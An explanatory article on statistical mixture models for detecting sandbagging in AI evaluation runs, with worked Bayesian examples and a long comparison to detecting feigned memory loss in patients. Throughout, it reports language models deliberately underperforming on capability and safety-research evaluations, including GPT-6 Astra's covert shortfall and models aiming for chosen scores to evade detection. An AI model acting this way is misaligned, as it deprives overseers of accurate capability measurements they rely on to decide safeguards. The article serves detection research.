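# Latent-class mixture models of honest and sandbagging evaluation runs

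## Why a low score may need a hidden variable

A language model may fail a test, such as one on finding software vulnerabilities, because it lacks the skill, or it may have the skill and fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The score can be the same either way. A latent-class mixture model is a statistical model for data that come from two or more groups when nobody has recorded which observation belongs to which group. The missing group label is called a latent variable because it affects the data without appearing in them. Here, the label is whether a test run was honest or sandbagging, and the mixture model uses the scores to estimate both the probability of each label and the skill itself.

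Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that evaluations of dangerous capabilities often trigger a company's safety plans, so a model that hides what it can do might reach the public with fewer safeguards than it needs.

### What counts as sandbagging

In an evaluation run, one model takes an evaluation once. The evaluation consists of several items, such as multiple-choice questions or programming tasks, and the score is the share of items the model gets right. Capability is the success rate the model would show if it honestly tried. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation. This usage goes back to *AI Sandbagging*, a paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

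Low scores also have innocent causes. A vague prompt can leave the required answer format unclear, and a code interpreter that crashes makes programming tasks fail regardless of the model's ability. Chance can also lower a score. A model with a capability of 60 per cent will score 40 per cent or less on a test of 50 independent items about once in 300 runs. Bad luck evens out over repeated runs, but a vague prompt or a broken tool lowers the score every time, much as sandbagging does, so an evaluator has to look for the cause to tell them apart.

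Taylor and colleagues distinguish elicitation from detection. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full capability, which doesn't require knowing why the model fell short. Detection means trying to establish that a particular model is sandbagging, without wrongly flagging harmless ones. In their exercise, one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell those models from benign ones.

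According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues found that leading models can underperform on evaluations of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their general performance, and that a model or the people in charge of it can control the score almost at will. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, says that a prompt told the model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might give dangerous information, and that the same model readily answered correctly under control instructions. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude from a good score on harmless material that a low score on dangerous material is genuine, and a model that can aim for a chosen score can underperform without scoring zero.

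### Underperformance without instructions

The models in that study followed the instructions in their prompt. Whether models underperform without being instructed to is a separate question, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that give them at least part of a motive to do so.

*Lessons from a Chimp* describes a case in which a model was given the goal of advancing mathematical research and told that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It scored lower when told about this deployment rule than when it wasn't, and its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer) stated the need to underperform. The prompt included both the goal and the conflicting rule, but no instruction to fail.

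Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, used a prompt to give the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 a hidden goal, then asked it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, a note described the questions as a proxy for dangerous capabilities and warned that evaluators would treat high performance as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi sandbagged on 43 per cent of questions with the note and on none without it. In about half the attempts with the note, Kimi's reasoning expressed doubt about it, and Kimi nearly always answered honestly. When its reasoning accepted the note, Kimi nearly always underperformed. The same model under the same prompt therefore gave both honest and sandbagged answers, depending on a state that the answers don't show but a latent variable can represent.

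The same researchers also looked for models that fake good behaviour on their own, and none of 13 open-weight reasoning models reliably did. Those trials tempted the models with misaligned actions and did not test for sandbagging, so the negative result is only indirect evidence about it.

Work on commercial models points the other way but combines several behaviours. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, from OpenAI's 2025 project with the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines a "covert action" as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The two organisations found such actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all in scenarios they had built for the purpose. Across 26 test evaluations, Apollo Research put the rate at 13 per cent for o3 and 8.7 per cent for o4-mini before corrective training, and below half a per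 cent after it. The evaluations covered sabotage and reward hacking as well as sandbagging, so none of these figures is a sandbagging rate.

In the most recent case, which involved no planted goal, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship, was quietly doing less work on safety research. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news summary of the report by IT之家, describes a test that used two versions of the same code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version read as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing, according to passages of the report quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially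 no gap.

Astra's shortfall was systematic and often covert, but its motive is much less clear. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote that the company had no evidence of strategy and that a simpler explanation was a model that finds the tasks dubious but prefers not to refuse openly. The results fit that explanation fairly well. IT之家 reports that the six-point gap was still 4.7 points after OpenAI removed open refusals and explicit decisions to withhold help, but only 0.75 points once it removed every attempt whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its capability or trying to influence decisions about its deployment, though it could not exclude motives absent from the written reasoning. The case is therefore good evidence of unprompted underperformance but weak evidence of sandbagging in the strict sense.

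Nobody knows how often this happens outside experiments. According to figures quoted by Mowshowitz, Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25 per cent of safety and alignment requests during OpenAI's internal use. OpenAI regards this as a possible lower bound. Astra's system card, quoted by the news site Transformer, acknowledges that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A small number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

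### Two piles of scores

Suppose a model takes the same 50-item test ten times and its scores, sorted, are 8, 10, 11, 13, 26, 28, 30, 31, 33 and 35. The average is 22.5, or 45 per cent, which falls in the gap between the four low scores and the six high ones. A single success rate is very unlikely to produce this pattern. If the rate were 45 per cent on every run, scores would typically differ from 22.5 by three or four items, but the lowest score here differs by more than 14.

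A mixture model assumes that an unseen draw first assigns each run to one of the piles, and that the run then gets a score from that pile's distribution. Fitting the model means using the scores to estimate each pile's centre, its share of the runs, and the probability that a given run belongs to it. These ten scores are far enough apart to sort by eye, but real piles overlap, and a score of 20 might come from either.

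If the higher-scoring runs are the honest ones, the model's capability is about 61 per cent and the overall average understates it by 16 points. But grouping the runs by score doesn't explain why the scores differ. The code interpreter may have crashed in the four low-scoring runs, for example.

A low score can look like measurement error, which would need no hidden label. In the usual account of measurement error, each score is the capability plus a random error that is equally likely to raise or lower it, so averaging repeated runs cancels the errors out. For a model with a capability of 60 per cent, one honest 50-item run typically misses that figure by about seven percentage points, and the average of 100 such runs misses it by about 0.7.

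Sandbagging only lowers the average score. Suppose 40 per cent of runs are sandbagged and succeed 20 per cent of the time, while the honest runs succeed 60 per cent of the time. The long-run average is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 per cent. With more runs, the average gets closer to 44 rather than 60, and the usual margin of error shrinks, so an evaluator who relies on it becomes more confident in a figure that is 16 points too low.

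### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A mixture model uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with data, to calculate the probability that a run is sandbagging. The prior is the probability of sandbagging before the score is known. The likelihood is the probability of the observed score under a given explanation, so there is one likelihood for an honest run and one for a sandbagging run. The rule combines these to give the posterior, which is the probability of sandbagging given the score.

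Suppose honest runs succeed on 60 per cent of the items in a ten-item test, sandbagging runs succeed on 20 per cent, and one run in ten is sandbagging. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 are honest, and about 38 of these will score exactly 3 out of 10 through bad luck. About 20 of the 100 sandbagging runs will also score 3. So about 20 of the 58 or so runs that score 3 are sandbagging, which makes the posterior probability that a run with this score is sandbagging about 34 per cent.

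A score of 3 is nearly five times as probable from a sandbagging run as from an honest one, but a run with that score is still more likely to be honest because honest runs are much more numerous. If 40 per cent of all runs were sandbagging, the same score would give a posterior probability of sandbagging of about 76 per cent.

The example treats the two success rates and the share of sandbagging runs as known. In practice, an evaluator knows none of them for certain, so a mixture model has to estimate them from the same scores it is sorting.

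### The closest published work

Searches found no published study that fits an honest/sandbagging mixture to scores from AI evaluation runs, though one may exist. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly tried to recover the hidden capability and have paid less attention to detecting sandbagging itself from a model's responses.

The most closely related statistical method is a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the data are under one explanation than under another. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, simulated an agent that earns reward for dangerous actions. Evaluators shut the agent down if its running test score reaches a safety threshold, and otherwise it later acts without supervision, so its best policy is to hold back during the test. The researchers compared the probability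 of a sequence of scores under that policy with its probability under honest incompetence, represented by an agent that always takes the least dangerous action. With a lenient threshold, the test separated the two almost perfectly. With the strictest threshold and only 100 unsupervised steps to follow, it was almost useless, because a sandbagging agent had so little room that it had to behave much like an incompetent one. The test requires both policies in advance and has no term for how common sandbagging is.

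*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied sandbagging in real language models. Item response theory estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A "person-fit" statistic then flags improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. The researchers told models to be as cautious as possible on a benchmark of harmful requests, so "sandbagging" in this study means raising a safety score, whereas elsewhere it means lowering a capability score. With the false-alarm rate set at 10 per cent, person-fit flagged 90 per cent of runs in which the caution applied to one category of harm, 97 per cent of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on, and only 35 per cent of runs in which it applied to every item. A uniform shift looks like an ordinary test-taker of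 a different ability, and catching most of those runs required a comparison with the model's own earlier results.

A third approach learns from labelled examples. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights and trained a classifier on how much the scores improved. They already knew which of their training models were sandbagging, whereas a latent-class model has to start without those labels.

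The method comes from general statistics and psychometrics. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) describes psychometric models that give each response a hidden indicator of whether it is an outlier, and estimate these indicators together with the properties of the test items. The closest human counterpart to sandbagging is patients feigning poor memory, which clinical neuropsychologists have long designed tests to detect.

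## The two-class model, step by step

The simplest honest/sandbagging mixture model describes the score of one run as the result of two random steps. The first step sets the class of the run. The latent indicator z is 1 (sandbagging) with probability π and 0 (honest) otherwise. The second step produces k, the number of correct answers out of n items, at the success rate that belongs to the class:

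z ~ Bernoulli(π)

k ~ Binomial(n, p) if z = 0

k ~ Binomial(n, q) if z = 1

The sign ~ means "has the distribution", and a Bernoulli draw is a single yes-or-no draw. The capability is p, the success rate under sandbagging is q, and the mixing weight π is the share of runs that are sandbagging. In this model, q must be lower than p, which also prevents the two class labels from being swapped.

A binomial distribution counts successes in n independent attempts that all have the same success rate. For an honest run, the probability of exactly k correct answers is

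Bin(k | n, p) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items are the correct ones. The formula for a sandbagging run has q in place of p.

An evaluator sees k but not z, and a given score can come from either class. Its total probability is therefore the sum over both:

P(k) = (1 − π) × Bin(k | n, p) + π × Bin(k | n, q)

Statisticians call this "summing out" z. For several independent runs, the likelihood is the product of one such sum per run, and fitting the model means finding values of p, q and π that make the observed scores probable. Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, can't handle hidden yes-or-no variables directly, so the *Finite Mixtures* chapter of its user guide shows how to fit mixture models using this sum.

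Once p, q and π have values, Bayes' rule gives the class probability, which is the sandbagging part of the sum divided by the whole:

P(z = 1 | k) = π × Bin(k | n, q) / P(k)

The same rule is easier to read in odds. The odds that a run is sandbagging equal π / (1 − π), the odds before seeing the score, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

LR = (q / p)ᵏ × ((1 − q) / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) appears in both likelihoods and cancels out. The ratio contains everything the score contributes, and π contributes the rest.

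### A 20-item example

Suppose a test has 20 items and one run in ten is sandbagging. Suppose also that an honest run gets each item right with probability 0.70, and a sandbagging run with probability 0.40. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Score out of 20 | Probability if honest | Probability if sandbagging | Likelihood ratio | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19.2% | 0.5% | 0.025 | 0.003 |
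| 10 | 3.1% | 11.7% | 3.8 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 1.2% | 16.0% | 13.3 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 18.0% | 46.6 | 0.84 |

Each correct answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.60 / 0.30, or 2. Replacing one correct answer with a wrong one raises the ratio by a factor of 3.5, so two such changes are enough to move the class probability from 0.30 to 0.84. A score of 11 has a ratio of about 1.1, which barely changes the prior probability.

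Honest runs outnumber sandbagging runs by nine to one, so sandbagging becomes the more probable explanation only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9, which happens once the score falls to 9. An evaluator who flagged every run with 9 or fewer correct answers would catch about 76 per cent of the sandbagging runs and wrongly flag 1.7 per cent of the honest ones. In 1,000 runs, the evaluator would flag about 76 sandbagging runs and 15 honest runs, so roughly one flag in six would be wrong.

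In practice the evaluator has to estimate the rates from the scores. The University of Oldenburg's teaching page *BCM-Ch06.1* does this for a textbook example by Lee and Wagenmakers in which the groups are far apart. Fifteen people take an exam of 40 true-or-false questions. Five score between 17 and 22, as if guessing, and ten score between 31 and 39. The Oldenburg version of the model is given neither the success rates nor the group sizes. It estimates success rates of 0.50 and 0.86, with 65 per cent of people in the higher group, and assigns all 15 correctly. But Lee and Wagenmakers made up the scores to contain two obvious groups, and according to the page, assignments become less clear-cut as the groups move closer together.

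### Letting the success rates vary

The binomial model assumes that every honest run has the same success rate, but Buran and Čadek (2026) report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations of language models often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially when the models work as agents. On a mathematics competition and a set of tool-use tasks, a statistical model that allowed for extra variation fitted the results much better. One plausible cause is that a change of prompt or an early mistake in a long task affects many items at once.

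The usual remedy is to give each run its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, which is a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The run then produces its score from a binomial with that rate. The combination is called the beta-binomial distribution. If the Beta distribution has parameters α and β, the probability of k correct answers is

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

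where B is the beta function, a standard function that makes the probabilities add up to one. The mean success rate is μ = α / (α + β). The sum α + β is the precision: the larger it is, the more alike the runs are.

The two classes now need two Beta distributions, and something has to keep the sandbagging one lower. Ortega, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort*, solved this problem for people who feign poor memory. Their model gives each person a hidden yes-or-no indicator and an individual success rate, and it links the means of the two groups by

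logit(μ_sandbagging) = logit(μ_honest) − δ, with δ greater than 0

in the terms used here. The logit of a rate is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(μ / (1 − μ)). Subtracting on this scale can never push a rate below 0, and a fixed δ always divides the odds of success by the same factor. The gap between 0.70 and 0.40 corresponds to a δ of 1.25, which divides the odds by 3.5. The same δ would lower an honest mean of 0.90 to 0.72. Ortega and colleagues also required the honest mean to be above 0.5, because their test offered two choices per question and guessing alone would get half of them right.

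We can add the extra spread to the 20-item example by drawing the honest rates from a Beta(7, 3) distribution and the sandbagging rates from a Beta(4, 6), which keeps the means at 0.70 and 0.40. Rates within each class then typically differ from the class mean by 14 or 15 percentage points.

| Score out of 20 | LR, fixed rates | Class probability, fixed rates | LR, varying rates | Class probability, varying rates |
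|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 46.6 | 0.84 | 3.7 | 0.29 |
| 5 | about 2,000 | above 0.99 | 13.8 | 0.61 |

A score of 8 is strong evidence of sandbagging when success rates are fixed, but weak evidence when they vary between runs. With fixed rates, an honest run scores exactly 8 only 0.4 per cent of the time, because it needs very bad luck on individual items. With varying rates, some honest runs have a low rate, and this probability rises to 2.7 per cent. Sandbagging runs also spread over more scores, so their probability of scoring exactly 8 drops from 18 to 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 runs, about 81 honest ones and 75 sandbagging ones now have an underlying success rate below 50 per cent. High scores, such as 14, also become weaker evidence that a run is honest.

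A longer test helps much less when the rates vary than when they are fixed. With fixed rates, a score of 40 out of 100 is about 220 million times more probable under sandbagging than under honesty. If the rates vary as above, the likelihood ratio for a run that gets 40 per cent of its items right never exceeds 6.75, however many items the test has. Adding items gives a more precise estimate of that run's rate, but some honest runs in this model also have a rate of 40 per cent.

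Letting the rates vary usually weakens the evidence, but not always. If only the sandbagging rates vary, a score of 2 out of 20 becomes about 11 times more probable under sandbagging, while its probability under honesty stays the same. The score is then stronger evidence of sandbagging, though it would have been decisive even with fixed rates.

Researchers have already fitted models of this form to AI data for other purposes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a beta-binomial latent class model to repeated judgments by language models, where the hidden class is the correct label for the item being judged. Of 182 fits, 181 passed the usual convergence checks, 14 of them only after a longer run. Fitting these models is therefore manageable, at least for data of that kind.

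*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits mixtures of one to four Beta distributions to repeated AI evaluations, in order to predict success over many attempts from only a few. Each task, rather than each run, has its own success rate. On 3,600 science questions with five attempts each, the method reduced the average prediction error for 60 attempts to 1.4 percentage points, from 13.7 for a method that treated each question's observed success rate as its true rate. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters chose a single Beta distribution in every one of those fits. One Beta distribution can be broad, or even peak at both ends, so it may describe sparse data about as well as two classes would. An evaluator with few items per run should expect the same difficulty in telling one broad distribution from two classes.

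### One indicator per model or one per run

Each person in Ortega and colleagues' study took the memory test once, so it made no difference whether the indicator belonged to the person or to the test session. A language model can take the same evaluation hundreds of times, so the evaluator has to decide whether each run has its own indicator or several runs share one.

With one indicator per model, all of a model's runs share the same z. The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the runs within each class first and mixes the two classes afterwards:

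(1 − π) × Bin(k₁ | n, p) × Bin(k₂ | n, p) × … + π × Bin(k₁ | n, q) × Bin(k₂ | n, q) × …

Here π is the share of models that sandbag. This version assumes that a model sandbags either every time it takes the evaluation or never, so evidence from repeated runs accumulates quickly. In the fixed-rate example, the probability that a model sandbags is 0.30 after one score of 10, 0.62 after two and 0.86 after three.

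With one indicator per run, each run gets its own draw of z, and π is the share of runs that are sandbagging. The likelihood now mixes the classes within each run before multiplying across runs. This version assumes that a model can sandbag in one run and try honestly in the next, and that its behavior in one run is independent of its behavior in the other, given p, q and π. If three runs each score 10, each has a separate class probability of 0.30.

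A nested version combines the model-level and run-level versions. Each model has its own tendency to sandbag, π_m, drawn from a distribution across models, and z marks each of its runs as sandbagging with that probability. A model can therefore sandbag occasionally, and one suspicious run raises the probability that its other runs are sandbagging without making it certain. The nested version reduces to the model-level version if every π_m is either 0 or 1, and to the run-level version if every π_m is the same.

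Two pairs of scores show how much the choice matters. The rates are again fixed at 0.70 and 0.40, and the average probability of sandbagging is 0.10 in all three versions. In the nested version, π_m follows a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, so most models almost never sandbag and a few nearly always do.

| Scores of two runs by one model | One indicator per model | One indicator per run | Runs nested within models |
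|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | 0.95 for both | 0.84 and 0.30 | 0.92 and 0.77 |
| 8 and 14 | 0.12 for both | 0.84 and 0.003 | 0.72 and 0.02 |

After scores of 8 and 14, the model-level version puts the probability of sandbagging at only 0.12, because a model that always sandbags would hardly ever score 14. If the model sandbagged in only one run, this version would not show it. The run-level version has the opposite weakness. With scores of 8 and 10, it does not use the information that both came from the same model.

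The model-level version doesn't fit Kimi K2.6, which sandbagged on only some attempts under the same prompt in the experiment by Haroen and colleagues. It would better fit a model trained to fail a particular evaluation every time. The nested version is safer when the evaluator doesn't know which kind of behaviour to expect, but it needs several runs from each of several models to estimate how the tendencies vary.

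Evaluation data already have layers of this kind. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on when an evaluation has collected enough responses, treats responses as nested within items and items within combinations of model and task. It uses partial pooling, which moves estimates based on few observations towards their group's average. Finer groups can reveal differences that coarser ones hide, but they need more data to estimate precisely. Giving every model its own π_m involves the same trade-off.

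The indicator is also easy to misplace in code. In Stan, a loop that applies the mixture formula to each observation gives each one its own class. Applying the formula once to the whole list puts all the observations in a single class, which the guide warns against. Sometimes the analyst does want a single class. Bob Carpenter's code in *Yes, despite what you may have heard, you can easily fit hierarchical mixture models in Stan* (2016) gives all observations one shared success rate, drawn from one of two Beta distributions with means of 0.25 and 0.75. This is the model-level version with varying rates.

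### The connection to likelihood-ratio tests

The evaluator can also use the likelihood ratio without a mixing weight, by picking a cut-off and classifying a run as sandbagging when the ratio exceeds it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more sandbagging if both distributions are known exactly.

A test can also omit the sandbagging distribution. The person-fit check that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used compares a run's answers with those of 171 comparison models, so it requires no assumption about how a sandbagging model behaves. But a strange pattern can have many causes, and the test doesn't measure whether sandbagging would make the pattern more probable. A likelihood ratio does measure this, but its accuracy depends on how well the assumed behaviour matches real sandbagging.

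Dyer and colleagues derived that behaviour from an incentive instead of choosing a value for q. Their simulated agent goes through a 50-step evaluation. At each step it picks one of five actions, and the outcome scores between 0 (totally safe) and 90 (extremely dangerous). The most dangerous action averages 78.4 points and the least dangerous 2.4. If the agent reaches the safety threshold, it loses the points it has earned and the unsupervised period that would have followed.

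The value of the best policy is therefore the expected points the agent keeps from the evaluation, plus 78.4 points per unsupervised step multiplied by the probability of survival. With 100 unsupervised steps, survival is worth 7,840 points, far more than the agent could earn during a strict evaluation. Dyer and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the agent switches to the action with the best chance of survival once its running total is high enough, and that it switches at a lower total when the unsupervised period is longer.

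In the simulations, the agent with a threshold of 1,000 points took the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten steps and then mixed in safer ones. With a threshold of 200, it switched to the least dangerous action sooner and kept to it more consistently.

The test compares two likelihoods, one for the sandbagging policy and one for honest incompetence. Each is a product of one probability per step, as the binomial likelihood is a product over items. Dyer and colleagues took sandbagging as the hypothesis to reject, so their ratio is the inverse of the one used above, and a large value favours incompetence. Their cut-off therefore controls how often the test mistakes a sandbagging agent for an incompetent one, the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation.

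They simulated 10,000 sequences under each hypothesis for every setting. With 500 points and a lenient threshold, the test separated the hypotheses almost perfectly, even when the agent could expect 10²⁰⁰ unsupervised steps. With 200 or 100 points, the test got worse more quickly as the unsupervised period grew. The exact point of failure is unclear because one passage describes the test as both almost useless and reasonably good at a threshold of 100 with 100 unsupervised steps.

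A threshold of 100 points is also an odd safety standard. Under the paper's outcome probabilities, an agent that always takes the least dangerous action would still reach 100 points, and so fail, in about 55 per cent of evaluations. The weakest results come from the evaluation that uses this threshold.

The survival model has one advantage over the two-class binomial: it uses the order of the scores, not just the total number of correct answers. The order is informative because the sandbagging agent's choice at each step depends on its score so far. A run in which the agent starts with dangerous successes and becomes cautious near the threshold looks quite different from one with the same successes scattered at random, but the binomial model gives both the same class probability.

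The test's sandbagging likelihood is correct only if the agent knows the threshold, knows how long it will later act unsupervised, and follows the optimal policy. Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could make sandbagging easier to detect by keeping agents unaware of how strict the test is or how much freedom they will have afterward. They also acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and sandbag in a way that evades it.

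## How the model has performed on people feigning poor memory

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when someone seeking compensation for an injury does badly on a memory test. The injury may have damaged the person's memory, or the person may be feigning, which clinicians call malingering. A clinician who misses a feigner helps that person get money they aren't owed, and one who wrongly suspects a patient may deprive them of a benefit they need and brand them a fraud.

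The traditional check is the below-chance rule. It uses a test with two choices per question, so a person who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right by guessing. Someone who scores well below half has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. Ortega and colleagues report that Pankratz, Fausti and Peed introduced this kind of test in 1975 for a young patient with hearing loss who had repeatedly sought compensation.

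The rule rarely flags an honest person, but it misses most feigners. On a 45-question test, guessing produces a score of 16 or lower about 4 per cent of the time, so only such scores count as suspicious. A feigner who chooses the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time would still score above 16 in about two attempts out of three. Test designers therefore moved to higher cut-offs based on the scores of earlier patients, but each new population needs its own norms. A latent-class model doesn't need norms, which would be useful for AI evaluations, where none exist.

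### Two experiments with known answers

Ortega and colleagues used the same computer task in both experiments. Participants saw 45 simple coloured drawings of furniture, food, animals and clothes for three seconds each. They then saw each drawing next to a new one and had to pick the one they had seen before.

For the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 22 students at Bielefeld University into two groups. Ten were to do their best, and 12 were to answer as they imagined a person with cognitive impairment would.

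The second experiment compared 12 hospital patients who had recently had a stroke with 12 students coached in how to feign. The students were warned not to exaggerate implausibly and told that some people with real impairments pass such tests. They were also told that a score near zero is easy to detect, and that answering at random would keep them at chance level and make them harder to catch.

| Group | People | Average score out of 45 | Range | Flagged by below-chance rule | Flagged by mixture model |
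|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest students | 10 | 44.8 | 44–45 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncoached feigners | 10 | 23.1 | 6–35 | 2 | 10 |
| Students who ignored the instruction to feign | 2 | 44.0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Stroke patients | 12 | 43.8 | 41–45 | 0 | 0 |
| Coached feigners | 12 | 28.6 | 23–37 | 0 | 12 |

The mixture model flagged all 22 people who actually feigned and none of the honest ones. The below-chance rule flagged only two of the feigners, both uncoached, who scored 6 and 14. The mixture model also estimated each person's probability of feigning. The least certain cases were a coached student with 37 correct answers (0.94) and a stroke patient with 41 (0.10). Ortega and colleagues suggest further testing for people whose probabilities fall in the middle.

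The model estimated the share of feigners along with its other parameters. In the second experiment, where half the participants were feigning, its estimate was 50.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 33 to 67. The prior already favoured values around one half, so the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. The researchers repeated the analysis with the share fixed at 50, 40 and 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the probability for the student with 37 correct answers fell to 0.85, but no participant's classification changed.

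The two students who ignored the instruction to feign each got 44 answers right, and the mixture model gave each a probability of feigning below 0.01. Ortega and colleagues left them out when calculating how many feigners the below-chance rule had caught. The mixture model found 10 of the 12 students told to feign, or all 10 of those who did. The second count makes more sense if the aim is to find scores that understate ability. A language model prompted to sandbag may also not comply, and an evaluator who treats the instruction as the true label would then count a correct classification as an error.

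The mixture model did much better than the below-chance rule, mainly because the groups' scores were so far apart. No participant in either experiment scored between 38 and 40, so a cut-off of 40 would have sorted all 46 people just as well, but the model found this gap without labels. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the feigners were relatively easy to identify and expect accuracy to fall in larger samples.

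They also describe the model as resistant to coaching, but the advice they gave the coached students mostly protected against the below-chance rule. Answering at random avoids that rule but leaves a feigner's score some 20 points below that of a typical stroke patient. Better advice would have been to get about 42 answers right. Two stroke patients had that score, and the model put their probability of feigning at about 0.04. A coached student with the same score would have received about the same probability, since the model uses only the score. This matters for language models because they can aim for a chosen score.

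Ortega, Labrenz and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Bayesian Latent Group Analysis*, called the earlier evidence preliminary and analysed the model's accuracy twice more. In 2014 the group reported that the model was also highly accurate in a sample of cognitively impaired patients. This time, changing the assumed share of feigners affected how many feigners the model caught, but not how many honest people it cleared.

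### When nobody knows who is feigning

Experimenters know which students they told to feign, but those students have no claim to win and may not behave like people who do. In studies of real claimants, nobody knows for certain who is feigning. Researchers usually classify claimants by their results on other tests, which means either accepting those tests' mistakes or dropping the people on whom the tests disagree.

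Mixed group validation gets around this by comparing groups that contain different shares of feigners. Suppose a test flags 12 per cent of people in a group where 10 per cent are feigning, and 44 per cent in a group where half are. Both results fit only if the test flags 84 per cent of feigners and 4 per cent of honest people. However, small chance differences can produce impossible answers. If chance lowered the first figure from 12 to 8 per cent, the same equations would give a false-alarm rate of minus 1 per cent. *A Bayesian Approach to Mixed Group Validation of Performance Validity Tests* (Mossman, Miller and colleagues, 2015) presents a version that avoids this problem and doesn't assume that experimental feigners behave like real ones.

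A larger study, *Trial 1 versus Trial 2 of the Test of Memory Malingering* (Mossman, Wygant and colleagues, 2017), instead applied a latent-class model to the records of 1,198 adults from one outpatient practice. Three quarters had claimed workers' compensation, and most of the rest were involved in lawsuits. Chronic pain, anxiety and depression were the most common diagnoses, and nothing suggested that anyone had a severe cognitive impairment.

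Everyone had taken three tests of effort: the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM), the Word Memory Test and the Computerized Assessment of Response Bias. About 70 per cent also had scores from part of a fourth test, the California Verbal Learning Test. The TOMM uses the same 50 items in two trials. According to its manual, a score below 45 on the second trial is a sign of feigning.

The model gives each person a single hidden class, genuine or feigning, which affects all of that person's scores. If the same people do badly on several tests, the pattern helps show who is feigning and how accurate each test is. The researchers sorted the scores on each TOMM trial into ten categories and estimated how common each category was in each class, without assuming that the scores followed a Beta distribution or any other curve.

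The researchers had to add a prior to make the model identifiable. The prior put the share of feigners between 10 and 60 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, with an average of 32 per cent. The model's estimates came out between 29 and 32 per cent. The data narrowed the range, to between 23 and 38 per cent in one analysis, but the central estimate still depends on the prior.

The second difficulty arose when the researchers put both TOMM trials into the model together. The two trials outweighed the other tests, and the TOMM in effect became the model's standard for who was feigning, although earlier research had shown that it misses many feigners. The researchers therefore analysed each trial separately alongside the other tests.

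Mossman and colleagues measured accuracy by the probability that a randomly chosen feigner scores lower than a randomly chosen honest person, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The Word Memory Test reached 0.91, TOMM Trial 1 reached 0.83, TOMM Trial 2 reached 0.76, and the other two tests reached about 0.73. The results barely changed when they treated the status of 181 people as known because it seemed obvious. Other studies have reported more than 0.90 for Trial 1. Mossman and colleagues attribute the difference to their decision to keep people who were hard to classify, since dropping such people almost guarantees a better result.

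The model also gives a likelihood ratio for each score. The probabilities below assume that 30 per cent of people are feigning.

| TOMM Trial 2 score | Share of people | Likelihood ratio | Probability of feigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.1% | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 49 | 8.7% | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| 48 | 2.8% | 24 | 0.91 |
| 47 | 1.3% | 25 | 0.91 |
| 46 | 1.1% | 210 | 0.99 |
| 45 or lower | 11.0% | 2,000 or more | about 1 |

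A perfect score lowers the probability of feigning from 0.30 to 0.17, so it is evidence of honesty but not proof. These figures imply that about four in ten feigners got every item on Trial 2 right. Mossman and colleagues suggest that some claimants or their lawyers learn about the test in advance, and that others realise by Trial 2 that it is easier than it first seemed. A person can therefore pass the TOMM honestly and still feign elsewhere in the assessment.

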